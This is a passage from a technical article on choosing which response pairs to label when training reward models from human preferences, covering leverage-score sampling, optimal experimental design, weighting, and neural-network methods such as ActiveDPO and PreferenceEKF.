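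The most informative comparison along this direction is therefore a fairly clear win. Entropy sampling, a common rule in active learning, instead picks comparisons with p closest to ½. Along a single direction, these have the shortest difference vectors, so the two responses are nearly identical and the label gives almost no information. With several features, a difference vector can be long and still leave the choice even. In the earlier model with weights of 1 per correct statement and −0.5 per hundred words, suppose one response has three more correct statements and 600 more words. The reward advantage is zero, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum and the label helps show how many extra words people will accept for each correct statement. This kind of information, about directions perpendicular to θ, keeps growing with the length of the difference vector.

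The peak at 2.4 also depends on a large-sample approximation. If people pick the better response 92 percent of the time, ten labels all agree with probability 0.42, and then the weight has no finite estimate. With a small budget, comparisons with a somewhat smaller reward gap are safer.

### Choosing comparisons before θ is known

The best comparison depends on the weights that the labels are supposed to determine. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that most such designs target the reward model rather than the policy, and it cites classical results showing that the best set of comparisons can depend strongly on the unknown rewards. In the one-direction example, a developer who guesses a weight of 1 will choose a length of s = 2.4. Those labels carry 42 percent of the information that the best length would give if the true weight is 2, and 58 percent if it is ½.

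One option is to ignore the problem and set every p to ½. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) do this in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* when they choose queries to learn a user's taste in generated images. They justify it by noting that p averages exactly ½ for pairs if θ has a Gaussian prior centered at zero. But information depends on the average of p(1 − p), which falls as the difference vector gets longer. With a standard normal prior on one weight and a vector of length 6, that average is about 0.064, so the value of ¼ given by p = ½ overstates the information almost fourfold. Setting every p to ½ also leads back to the plain determinant of XᵀX, which favors long vectors.

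A more accurate approach is to buy some *pilot labels*, fit a rough θ, and use it to choose the rest. Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues (2015), in *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, analyze a version with two stages:

1. Label a uniform sample of the pool and compute a rough estimate θ₁.
2. Use θ₁ to find the design that minimizes tr(I_λ⁻¹I_U), where I_λ is the information per label under the design and I_U is the average over the pool.
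3. Draw the second batch mostly from that design and partly at random from the whole pool, and fit θ to the second batch alone.

The random part protects against a misleading pilot. In a second batch of m labels, its share is m^(−1/6), or a quarter when m is 4,096 and a tenth when m is one million.

The trace in step 2 is proportional to the average excess log loss on the pool, so this design optimizes prediction rather than the weights themselves. In the two-feature pool, if all choices are about equally uncertain, the trace is 2 under both uniform and leverage sampling. The best design lowers it to 1.2, which means 40 percent fewer labels for the same accuracy. It gives harmfulness 9 percent of the labels, compared with 1 percent under uniform sampling and 50 percent under leverage sampling. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, it would also reduce the standard error of the harmfulness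 weight from 0.29 to 0.10 and barely change that of the length weight. Sampling in proportion to the square roots of the leverage scores produces this split. Kolossov and colleagues derive the same rule for average prediction error when the noise is constant and the fit uses reweighting.

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, for maximum likelihood estimation, no other choice of comparisons can improve on the leading term of their error bound, so one extra round of selection is enough when the number of labels is large. But the pilot must estimate p(1 − p) roughly correctly for every comparison in the pool. In the earlier example where people switch from one response to the other at an unknown point t among N comparisons, a uniform pilot needs on the order of N labels to find t. By then, a second round can no longer save labels, and only a method with many rounds helps.

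*FIRAL* (2024) applies a closely related criterion to multiclass classification. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so *FIRAL* solves a continuous version and then rounds the solution to actual examples.

A small pilot is sometimes enough. Kolossov and colleagues selected images for a logistic regression with 2,048 features, and the final test error was about the same whether the pilot model was trained on 14,720 or 1,472 separate images. They also show that a more accurate pilot does not always lead to better selection, because the best choice given an uncertain pilot can differ from the best choice if the pilot were exactly right.

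Combining the two batches in one fit requires care because the pilot labels influence which comparisons are chosen next, so the combined labels aren't independent draws from one distribution. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) avoids this by treating the design as fixed once the pilot is complete and separately analyzing the second batch, whose draws are independent given the pilot.

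### Pairs whose winner is already clear

Zhao and Jun object to D-optimal and G-optimal designs even when θ is known. Both criteria depend on the width of the confidence interval for each reward difference, but not on where the interval lies. Suppose the estimated advantage is 3 ± 2 in one comparison and 0.2 ± 0.5 in another. A rule that queries the widest interval picks the first comparison, although the winner is already clear because the interval runs from 1 to 5. The second interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so the winner is still uncertain.

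Their target is to rank every pair in the pool correctly. The estimate gets the winner of comparison x right if its error is smaller than |x · θ|. With m labels, the error is at most of order √(xᵀH(λ)⁻¹x/m), where H(λ) is the Fisher information per label. The number of labels needed is therefore proportional to the largest value of xᵀH(λ)⁻¹x/(x · θ)² over the pool, and the best design solves

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_x \frac{x^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} x}{(x\cdot\theta)^2} .$$

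Without the denominator, this would be a G-optimal design for binary choices.

Since θ is unknown, their main algorithm works in rounds. It starts with a warm-up batch from a G-optimal design. In each later round, it computes a design for the comparisons whose winners are still unclear, collects labels, refits the model, and drops every comparison whose estimated advantage exceeds a threshold that halves each round. It can still collect labels for a dropped comparison if they help settle others.

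The greedy version is simpler. It always queries the comparison with the largest value of

$$D(x) - |x\cdot\hat\theta| ,$$

where D(x) is the half-width of the confidence interval. This is the amount by which the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero. In the example above, it is −1 for the first comparison and 0.3 for the second, so the greedy rule asks about the second.

The saving is clearest in the earlier example, where each of d comparisons tests one weight, and every weight is 1 except one, which is a small ε. Taking account of the intervals' positions cuts the labels needed from order d/ε² to order d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, with the factors of p(1 − p) included, the objective above is about 40,000 for the D-optimal design, which divides the labels equally. The minimum is about 900, reached by giving 44 percent of the labels to the comparison that tests the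 small weight.

This target has drawbacks too. Suppose a developer buys 8,100 labels in the best proportions for d = 100. The standard error is 0.033 for the small weight and 0.33 for each of the others, a third of the weight in every case. With equal shares, the standard error for each large weight would be 0.25, but the small weight's would be 0.22, so its estimate would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. Zhao and Jun's design is far better at picking the winner of every pair in the pool but somewhat worse at measuring the large weights. Their estimate makes it harder to score a new response that gains on one heavily weighted feature and loses on another, because the reward depends on the difference between two roughly measured numbers.

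Near-ties also may not be worth so many labels. When the advantage is 0.1, people choose the better response 52.5 percent of the time, and picking the wrong one lowers the reward by only 0.1 units. The required number of labels grows as the inverse square of the smallest advantage, and a pool of a million comparisons will contain some very small advantages. A developer who cares about the size of mistakes would do better to stop labeling before every winner is certain.

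The guarantee for the main algorithm is also far from usable at language-model scale, because the number of warm-up labels grows with the square of d. With 768 features, the formula requires over 800 million labels even if every choice is an even split, before a further logarithmic factor. The guarantee also requires a lower limit on p(1 − p) across the pool, and that limit depends on θ. The greedy rule needs neither the warm-up formula nor the limit, but its label count is proven only for the example with d separate weights. In Zhao and Jun's tests, both methods used labels more efficiently than existing ones.

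### Fitting with or without weights

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, reweighting a leverage-score sample to match the pool is unnecessary. Selection depends only on x, and the labels follow the same θ for any x, so an unweighted fit also converges to the true θ. The weights then only add variance, because they give the most influence to the comparisons with the lowest leverage scores, which are expected to be least informative.

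The effect can be large. Suppose a pool has length as its only feature, the responses differ by one sentence in 900,000 comparisons and by ten sentences in 100,000, and the true weight is 0.05 per sentence. Leverage sampling takes 92 percent of its labels from the ten-sentence comparisons. With 200 labels, the standard errors of the weight are approximately:

| Selection and fit | Standard error |
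|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.044 |
| Leverage sampling, weighted fit | 0.045 |
| Leverage sampling, unweighted fit | 0.015 |

The weighted fit wastes the whole advantage of selecting better comparisons, and it would need about nine times as many labels to match the unweighted fit. This qualifies the earlier finding that leverage sampling does not help to average out evenly spread noise. That finding holds for the weighted fit. (In the length and harmfulness pool, both fits give the same answer, because all comparisons that test the same feature have equal weights.)

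Ma, Mahoney and Yu (2013) analyze leverage-score sampling for linear regression in *A Statistical Perspective on Algorithmic Leveraging*. The variance of the weighted fit depends on the inverse of each leverage score, so comparisons with tiny scores can make it arbitrarily large. Neither leverage sampling nor uniform sampling always gives lower variance, although leverage sampling has the better worst-case guarantee. They propose two remedies. The first drops the weights from the fit, which usually brought the estimate closer to the true parameters in their experiments. The second keeps the weights but draws part of the sample uniformly. If that part is 10 percent, for example, no weight exceeds ten times its value under uniform sampling. In their experiments, this remedy also brought the estimate closer to the fit on the full data.

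Kolossov and colleagues prove that, when the linear model is correct, the best weighted method can be worse than the best unweighted one by an arbitrarily large factor. In one single-feature example, the factor is more than 30. Statisticians have also moved towards unweighted fits for logistic regression. *Optimal Sampling for Generalized Linear Models under Measurement Constraints* (2019) uses a small pilot sample to choose A-optimal sampling probabilities when labels are expensive, and *Unweighted estimation based on optimal sample under measurement constraints* (2022) proposes a more efficient, unweighted estimator for the same samples.

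The argument reverses if the model is wrong. In the same length pool, suppose people like a little more detail but dislike padding, so the longer response wins 70 percent of the one-sentence comparisons and 40 percent of the ten-sentence ones. No single weight per sentence fits both. The best fit to the whole pool is about 0.03, which agrees with the majority preference on 90 percent of the comparisons. A weighted leverage sample converges to this value. An unweighted one converges to about −0.04, which gets that 90 percent wrong, and adding labels makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

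Errors in the labels can cause the same problem. Du and colleagues consider a language-model judge whose deviations from human preferences balance out over an ordinary set of comparisons. Active selection changes the mix of comparisons, so the deviations may no longer balance out. Checking the judge on a uniform sample would not reveal this.

Kong, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Subdata Selection for Measurement-Constrained Linear Regression under Model Misspecification*, offer a partial defense of unweighted fits. They add an unknown error term to a linear model and look for the fixed subset whose unweighted fit best predicts the whole pool. The answer depends on the pattern of the error, which nobody knows before labelling. Averaged over all possible patterns with equal probability, however, the expected loss is smallest for the subset S that minimizes

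$$\operatorname{tr}\big[X^\top X\,(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}\big] ,$$

where X_S contains the selected rows. This is the linear version of the trace that Chaudhuri and colleagues minimize, and it is the same criterion that would be best if the model were correct.

This result depends mostly on the averaging. A random pattern in a large pool is nearly unrelated to anything a selection rule uses, so it acts like extra noise. A dislike of padding is a different kind of error because it affects precisely the comparisons with the highest leverage. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover every structured error. In their simulations, the method predicted much better than leverage or uniform sampling, especially with 100 labels, and the size of the error term barely changed the methods' ranking. But the error was the sine of a sum of 15 squared features, which oscillates so fast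 that it resembles noise. Their theory also covers only least squares, and they expect a version for logistic regression to need pilot estimates.

A developer who draws comparisons at random and records the selection probabilities can compute both the weighted and unweighted fits from the same labels. If the fits differ by more than chance would explain, the model is probably wrong and the weighted fit is safer. In the padding example, the gap of 0.07 is about 1.6 standard errors with 200 labels and 3.7 with 1,000. This check is impossible after deterministic selection, because the omitted comparisons had no chance of being selected and weighting can't correct for that.

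## Why the guarantees do not carry over to neural reward models

Developers often train every layer of a reward model on the preference labels instead of fitting weights to frozen features. The proofs behind leverage-score sampling then fail because they assume that features stay fixed, that the pool has more comparisons than features, that sampling weights affect the fit, and that the reward difference is linear in θ. Each of these problems has at least a partial fix.

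### Training moves the features

Sampling by leverage scores preserves ‖Xθ‖ for the matrix X that produced the scores. If training changes the feature map, the fitted model depends on a different matrix. Suppose a pretrained network gives all 1,000 comparisons in a pool the difference vector (1, 0), although in ten of them one response contains an invented citation. Every comparison then has a score of 1/1,000. If training teaches the network to detect invented citations, those ten vectors become (1, 1) and their scores rise to 1/10. But because the original scores are equal, sampling by them is uniform, and 20 labels miss all ten comparisons with probability 82 percent. The network then has no labels that would teach it the distinction, so the new feature never appears, and recomputing the scores after training doesn't show that those comparisons were missed.

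The matrix Chernoff bound fails for two reasons. First, the term for comparison i has size τ_i/(m q_i), where τ_i is now the score under the trained features but q_i is still based on the old ones. In the example, the largest term is 100/m, compared with 2/m under sampling by the new scores, so the formula requires 50 times as many draws. Second, the bound requires a matrix that does not depend on the draws, but the trained features depend on which comparisons the developer labelled, so the terms of the sum are no longer independent.

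Splitting the budget into two batches fixes both problems. The developer trains the whole network on the first batch, freezes everything except the output layer, recomputes the leverage scores and fits a new output layer to a second batch. Given the first batch, the features are fixed, so the least-squares guarantee applies again. But it only guarantees a fit close to that of the best output layer for those features, and no output layer can make up for a distinction that the network didn't learn from the first batch.

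### Gradients as features

Another approach treats the whole network as approximately linear in its parameters. Let w be the list of all trainable parameters and w₀ their values before training. For small changes,

$$r_w(s,a) \approx r_{w_0}(s,a) + \nabla r_{w_0}(s,a)\cdot (w - w_0).$$

Subtracting this expression for one response from the same expression for another gives a known starting difference plus g_i · (w − w₀), where g_i is the difference between the two gradients. This is a linear reward model with g_i as the difference vector and w − w₀ as the weights. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a linearized network learns exactly as linear regression does, with inner products of gradients, known as the *neural tangent kernel*, in place of inner products of inputs.

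The accuracy of the linear approximation depends on how far training moves the parameters. For a reward of w₁w₂x with both parameters starting at 1, raising each to 1.1 gives a true reward of 1.21x and a linearized reward of 1.20x. Doubling each gives a true reward of 4x and a linearized reward of 3x.

When the reward is v · φ(s, a), the last-layer features φ(s, a) are the gradient with respect to the output weights v, and the gradient with respect to the earlier layers is v times the derivative of φ. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) uses this split to write the neural tangent kernel as a sum of two parts. If a new output layer starts at zero, the part from the earlier layers is zero, so leverage scores from the full gradient equal those from last-layer features. The two sets of scores diverge as v grows.

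Evidence that language models stay in the linear regime during fine-tuning is mixed. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that training often behaves like regression with a fixed gradient kernel when a prompt turns the task into predicting a masked word, which is not how a reward model with a new output layer is set up. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linearized version, and proposes regularization to keep the two close. It also notes earlier results in which fine-tuning was not close to linear.

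A developer who keeps a reward model in the linear regime to preserve a sampling guarantee may need more labels as a result. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites proofs that fully nonlinear networks can learn from fewer samples than kernel methods because they find the features that matter for the target.

### When every score equals 1

With gradients as features, d is the number of trainable parameters. For LLaMA 7B that is about 7 billion, far more than the number of comparisons in any pool. In that case, as noted earlier, the difference vectors are usually linearly independent and every score is 1, so the scores rank nothing. The proof takes two lines:

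- If the rows of X are linearly independent, some θ satisfies x_i · θ = 1 and x_j · θ = 0 for every other j.
- For this θ the ratio (x_i · θ)²/‖Xθ‖² is 1, its largest possible value, so τ_i = 1.

The subspace embedding theorem still holds, but it is useless here because the rank is n, so the formula requires more draws than the pool has comparisons.

Isolating one comparison in this way may take an enormous θ, however. Two comparisons with difference vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) each have a leverage score of 1, though they are nearly identical. A θ that gives the first a reward difference of 1 and the second a difference of 0 is (1, −100). The ridge leverage scores from the section on least squares avoid this problem by penalizing the length of θ:

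$$\tau_i(\lambda) = x_i^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} x_i = \max_{\theta} \frac{(x_i\cdot\theta)^2}{\|X\theta\|^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|^2}.$$

With λ = 0.1, both comparisons have a score of about 0.48, so together they count as roughly one.

As before, the ridge scores sum to the effective dimension, which is the sum of s/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s of XᵀX. Suppose the j-th eigenvalue is c/j² and c/λ = 10,000. Each term is then 1/(1 + j²/10,000), and the sum is about 157 even with millions of features. The first 100 directions contribute about 78 of that. Dividing λ by 100 raises the total to about 1,570. If the eigenvalues fall only as c/j, a pool of a million comparisons has an effective dimension of about 46,000 at the original λ. The saving therefore depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall, which a developer can measure before buying labels.

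Ridge scores can be computed from the inner products between pairs of comparisons, without a matrix with billions of columns. *On Fast Leverage Score Sampling and Optimal Learning* (Rudi, Calandriello and colleagues, 2018) defines them as the diagonal entries of XXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹, where XXᵀ holds these inner products, up to a rescaling of λ by n, the number of comparisons. For a million comparisons, XXᵀ has a trillion entries, so the paper approximates the scores from small subsets of the comparisons while lowering λ in stages.

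In their setting, the effective dimension governs the sample size for leverage sampling, and n times the highest ridge score governs it for uniform sampling. If every difference vector has length 1, n times the highest ridge score is at most n/λ. In the example with eigenvalues c/j², that limit is about 16,400, so leverage sampling could reduce the sample size by a factor of at most 105 compared with uniform sampling. But these sample sizes count columns of a kernel matrix, chosen to speed up a regression whose labels are all available, rather than labels to collect.

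The earlier bound for regression with convex constraints is a bound on the number of labels, with the effective dimension in place of d. For a linearized network, a natural constraint is a cap on the length of w − w₀, the distance training moves the parameters. A small cap reduces the effective dimension and keeps the linearization accurate. But the guarantee only compares the fit with the best linearized model inside the cap, which may be a poor model.

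Sparse reward weights can also reduce the number of labels needed when d is large. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) assumes that only k of the d weights are nonzero. With m labels, the best achievable squared error then falls from order d/m to order k log(d/k)/m. For d = 4,096 and k = 50, the same error requires about 19 times fewer labels, ignoring constants. Reaching this rate exactly requires a search over all subsets of k features, but a fit with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights comes close under conditions on XᵀX. Sparse methods also predicted better in the paper's experiments on language-model preference data.

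The result takes the comparisons as given, so it provides no rule for choosing them. It also assumes fixed features, although developers train them in practice, as stated in a footnote. Sparsity also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating an embedding doesn't change the set of linear reward models or the leverage scores, but it can turn a weight vector with 50 nonzero entries into one with 4,096. A pretrained network's coordinates may not be the ones in which human preferences are sparse.

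### When sampling weights lose their effect

Leverage sampling overrepresents unusual comparisons, and the weights 1/(m q_i) correct for this in the fit. The weights work because a linear model usually has to accept errors on some comparisons to reduce errors on others. A large network can fit every label, which removes this tradeoff.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those of an unweighted fit. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. Flipping 5 percent of the image labels made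 little difference, because the network could still fit the noisy sample. Disagreement among annotators would therefore not be enough to keep the weights effective.

The logistic loss explains why the effect of the weights fades. Once a model ranks every labelled pair correctly, further training keeps increasing the margins. At a large margin z the loss is about e^(−z), and a weight of 100 changes it to 100e^(−z) ≈ e^(−(z − 4.6)). The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin, which matters a great deal when margins are around 5 and hardly at all when they are around 500.

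For a linear model, θ converges to the direction that maximizes the smallest margin relative to θ's length. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights cannot change this direction. Giving a comparison a weight of 3 is equivalent to listing it three times, and extra copies do not change the smallest margin. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves versions of this result for linear models and for multilayer networks that can separate the data.

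Wang and colleagues argue that the problem comes from the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the network. They propose a loss that falls like a power of the margin z, such as 1/z. With 1/z, a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 100, however large the margin is. The table uses an example with two comparisons, whose difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first response wins both, and the second comparison has a weight of 100. For the best θ of each length, the table shows the ratio of the second comparison's predicted reward advantage to the first's.

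| Length of θ | Logistic loss | Loss falling as 1/z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 4.64 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 4.64 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 4.64 |

On image datasets, the reweighted power-law loss beat the reweighted cross-entropy loss by up to 9 percent in test accuracy. But the power-law loss does not come from the Bradley-Terry model, so when a reward model is trained with it, the difference between two fitted rewards no longer estimates the log-odds of a choice.

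Stopping training early is simpler. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, while the most strongly weighted models in Byrd and Lipton's experiment took over 100 to settle. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four digit classes, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. The network separated the two rare classes only at about step 183 with the ordinary loss, but made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70 with the reweighted loss. In their simplified model of this effect, both versions end at the same solution. A reward model that trains for only a few passes may therefore still respond to sampling weights, but the agnostic theorems don't cover it because they concern the minimizer of the weighted loss.

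A penalty on the squared length of the parameters also restores some of the weights' effect, since it stops margins from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton object that this effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, and nobody has a principle for choosing a strength that produces the desired effect. Training only the last layer on many more labels than it has features usually avoids the problem, because noisy labels then prevent a perfect fit. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting in this setting and cites evidence that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones.

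Even when weights correct the bias from choosing which examples to label, they may not improve a neural network. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives weights that make the loss on actively chosen examples an unbiased estimate of the loss on the pool. The weights brought a linear regression close to the fit from the fully labelled pool, but they slightly worsened both test loss and accuracy in a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified digits.

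They explain this by two biases that partly cancel. Active selection favors hard examples, which makes the loss look too high, while overfitting makes the training loss look too low. Removing the first bias leaves the second uncorrected. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation on a type of network that overfits little. Such a network should have gained from the correction but did not, so the explanation is at best incomplete. The paper suggests that the tradeoff between bias and variance accounts for both results.

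Losing the weights does less harm if the network can represent the true preferences. In the earlier padding example, people liked one extra sentence and disliked ten, so no single weight per sentence could fit both. A network can learn both patterns, and with enough labels on each, the weighted and unweighted fits agree. With few labels, the mix of comparisons still matters. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training images, the network's predictions shifted toward the other class, and reweighting did not shift them back. A leverage-based sample can therefore have a lasting effect on a neural reward model, with no reliable way to correct for it during training.

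The weights remain useful for testing. A trained reward model is a fixed function, so a weighted average of its loss over separately drawn test comparisons gives an unbiased estimate of its loss on the pool. Farquhar and colleagues recommend this use even for networks whose training does not benefit from weights.

### What is proved beyond linear functions

The strongest results outside the linear case concern *single-index models*, in which the average label is f(x · θ) for some function f, called the link. If f is a sigmoid or a rectifier (max(0, u)), the model is a network with one neuron. The subspace embedding proof does not work for these models, because the vectors f(Xθ) do not form a subspace and a single r by r matrix cannot represent them all.

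Gajjar, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Agnostic Active Learning of Single Index Models with Linear Sample Complexity*, prove by other means that leverage sampling still preserves the distance between any two such vectors, apart from a small additive error. For a known f with f(0) = 0 and slope at most 1, order d/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors, give a fit with

$$\|f(X\hat\theta) - y\|^2 \;\le\; C\,\|f(X\theta^*) - y\|^2 + \varepsilon\,\|X\theta^*\|^2 ,$$

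where C is a constant and θ* is the best fit to the pool. The additive term is unavoidable, since some pools would otherwise need a number of labels exponential in d. They prove a similar bound when f is unknown and the algorithm fits it along with θ, at the cost of a factor of log² n.

For noisy choices, the constant C makes this bound almost useless. With labels of ±1 and 70 percent agreement, the best fit has a loss of 0.84 per comparison, while a model that always predicts 0 has a loss of 1. If C is above 1.19, the model that always predicts 0 satisfies the bound even though it has learned nothing.

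*Active Regression for Single-Index Models with Unknown Link Functions* (Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces C with 1 + ε, still with an unknown link. Its algorithm samples by Lewis weights and works for errors measured by sums of absolute values, squares, or higher powers. For squared error, where the Lewis weights are the leverage scores, it needs on the order of d/ε² labels, times powers of log n.

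This result removes the need to assume the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. For example, if annotators misread one comparison in ten and answer it at random, the probability of choosing the better response levels off at 95 percent instead of approaching 100. The link function can take this shape, and the theorem also allows the developer to restrict it to functions that treat the two responses symmetrically.

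The label counts are large, though. At 70 percent agreement the signal is 0.16 per comparison, and since the slope of f is at most 1, the average squared value of x · θ* is at least 0.16. The permitted excess loss is therefore at least ε(0.84 + 0.16) = ε. Keeping this loss to a tenth of the signal requires ε = 0.016, which takes about 3,900 labels per feature before constants and logarithms, compared with 52 in the linear case. With 768 features, the total is 3 million labels.

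A neural reward model also lies outside this class, even if the reward is a single rectified neuron, max(0, φ · θ). If φ · θ is 3 for one response and 1 for the other, the reward difference is 2. If the values are −1 and −3, the reward difference is 0. In both cases x · θ is 2, so no function of x · θ can give both reward differences. The difference depends on two indices, one for each response. Gajjar and colleagues leave agnostic guarantees for sums of several single-index functions to future work. A deep network is much further from the class they cover, since it applies such functions in layers and learns the weights of every layer.

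### Methods that developers can use

The simplest substitute is to compute leverage scores from the last-layer features of the pretrained network. With d = 4,096 and a pool of a million comparisons, the scores vary and are cheap to compute. If the network stays frozen and the developer fits only the output layer, all the linear guarantees hold, relative to the best output layer. If the other layers train too, the scores become a heuristic. (*Reviving The Classics* applies D-optimal selection to such features.)

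Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, use gradients instead. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on preference labels. DPO treats the log-ratio between the trained model's probability of a response and the original model's probability as an implicit reward. ActiveDPO repeatedly selects the comparison with the largest value of

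$$g_i^\top V^{-1} g_i ,$$

where g_i is the difference between the two responses' gradients, and V is the sum of gⱼgⱼᵀ over the comparisons already selected, plus a multiple of the identity. This is a ridge leverage score relative to the selected comparisons. By the determinant formula, choosing the largest one is also greedy D-optimal design with every choice treated as equally uncertain.

To make the calculation feasible, the method computes gradients only for small adapter matrices (LoRA), which amount to 1 or 2 percent of the model's parameters, and compresses them to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. Each round of the experiments generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selects 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. Ordinary leverage scores would be useless for this pool, because the three pairs for each prompt form a triangle and, if the gradients are otherwise linearly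 independent, every pair scores 2/3. Scores relative to the selected comparisons differ between pairs, but after ten rounds V covers at most 500 of the 8,192 dimensions. In the remaining directions only the multiple of the identity counts, so longer gradient differences score higher. This helps explain why the method first scales all gradients to length 1. Without scaling, response length affects the choice, though the paper describes the bias as favoring short responses in one passage and long ones in another. Scaling improved results on question answering and had little effect on summarization.

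For very wide, fully connected networks, Lin and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated reward difference is at most a multiple of √(gᵢᵀV⁻¹gᵢ) plus a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. That term is roughly proportional to the inverse sixth root of the width, so halving it takes a network about 64 times as wide. The proof also assumes that the kernel matrix has no zero eigenvalue, which makes the gradients linearly independent. For a pool of separate pairs, this independence makes every ordinary leverage score equal 1.

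The paper acknowledges that its proof is missing a step for transformers, the architecture of every model it tests. The theorem also assumes a regularized training objective, which the experiments do not use. Even where the theorem applies, it bounds the error for a given set of labels and does not show that this way of choosing comparisons needs fewer labels than uniform sampling.

The experiments used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on summarization and long-form question answering. A reward model trained on human preferences both supplied the labels and scored the results. ActiveDPO generally produced the highest rewards, although it only matched the other methods on summarization with Llama-2-7B. A competing rule based on reward differences did worse than random selection on Llama-2. The method of Das and colleagues, which assumes a linear reward, gave inconsistent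 results, but that comparison is confounded because ActiveDPO generated new responses from the improved model in every round, while the linear method kept the original ones.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data and then trained each on three preference datasets. The same dataset produced the highest win rate for one copy and the lowest for the other. Comparisons selected from a pool using one network's scores may therefore be poorly suited to the next model trained on them.

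*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces the number of parameters instead of compressing gradients. Its method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a reward network on a small labelled set and records the parameters at each step. A singular value decomposition then finds the 200 main directions in which the parameters moved. After that, the parameters are written as w* + Az, where w* is their value at the end of this initial training, A contains the directions, and only the 200 numbers in z can change. PreferenceEKF keeps a Gaussian distribution over z and updates it after each label with an extended Kalman filter, which linearizes the predicted choice probability around the current estimate.

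PreferenceEKF samples 100 reward models from this distribution and selects the comparison whose label would give the most information about z. A comparison scores highly when the sampled models predict different winners, each with high probability. The score is zero if every model gives both options a probability of one half, because the label would then be pure noise. The method handles two of the failures above, because 200 dimensions are few enough to rank comparisons and the linearization is updated as the network trains.

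Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 queries each and labels generated from the true reward. It predicted held-out choices as well as or better than four other ways of tracking uncertainty, and it trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of networks. But a version that chose its queries at random also matched or beat the other methods, so part of the advantage comes from the filter rather than the choice of comparisons. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well across methods. With labels from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods predicted choices well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences in taste that a single Gaussian can't represent.

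PreferenceEKF has no proven bound on the number of labels it needs. The best reward model may lie outside the 200 directions it searches, in which case more labels would not find it. The main experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, which have only a few thousand parameters. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of a language model.

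## Labelled comparisons and the responses a trained policy produces

The least-squares theorems guarantee good predictions on the pool. A developer also needs good predictions on new prompts and on the responses that a policy produces after training on the reward. A larger unlabelled pool is enough to extend the guarantee to new comparisons from the same source. Covering a trained policy's responses is much harder, and even unlimited labels may not be enough if the linear model is wrong.

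### New comparisons from the same source

Suppose the pool consists of independent draws from a fixed source, such as users' prompts with two responses each from the starting policy. Chen and Price compare the fit with the best linear fit to the whole source. Their bound depends on

$$K = \max_x \; x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top],$$

where the maximum runs over every difference vector that the source can produce. This is the K of the least-squares bounds, with the source in place of the pool. A pool of order K log(d/δ) + K/ε unlabelled comparisons is large enough. Order d/ε labels from it then give an expected squared error, on a fresh comparison, of at most ε times the average squared residual of the best fit.

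The proof uses a hypothetical fit to the pool with every comparison labelled. The pool is a uniform sample of the source, so the bound for uniform sampling implies that this fit is close to the best one. The fit from d/ε labels is close to the hypothetical fit, but only as measured on the pool. Extending this result to the source requires the pool's average of (x · θ)² to be within a quarter of the source's average for every θ. By the matrix Chernoff bound, a pool of the stated size meets this condition with probability at least 1 − δ.

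If 1 percent of the source's comparisons concern harmfulness and the rest concern length, K is 100. With ε = 0.019 and δ = 0.01, the formulas give a pool of about 5,800 comparisons and 105 labels, ignoring constants. The extra comparisons take computing time but no annotators' time.

A researcher cannot tell from the pool alone whether it is large enough, because K is a property of the source. If only one comparison in 10,000 concerns harmfulness, K is 10,000, and a pool of 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing none. In a pool with none, every leverage score is 1/1,000, so the pool looks perfectly even. If the features have no upper limit, K can be infinite, and then the theorem gives no bound for any pool.

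### Leverage outside the pool

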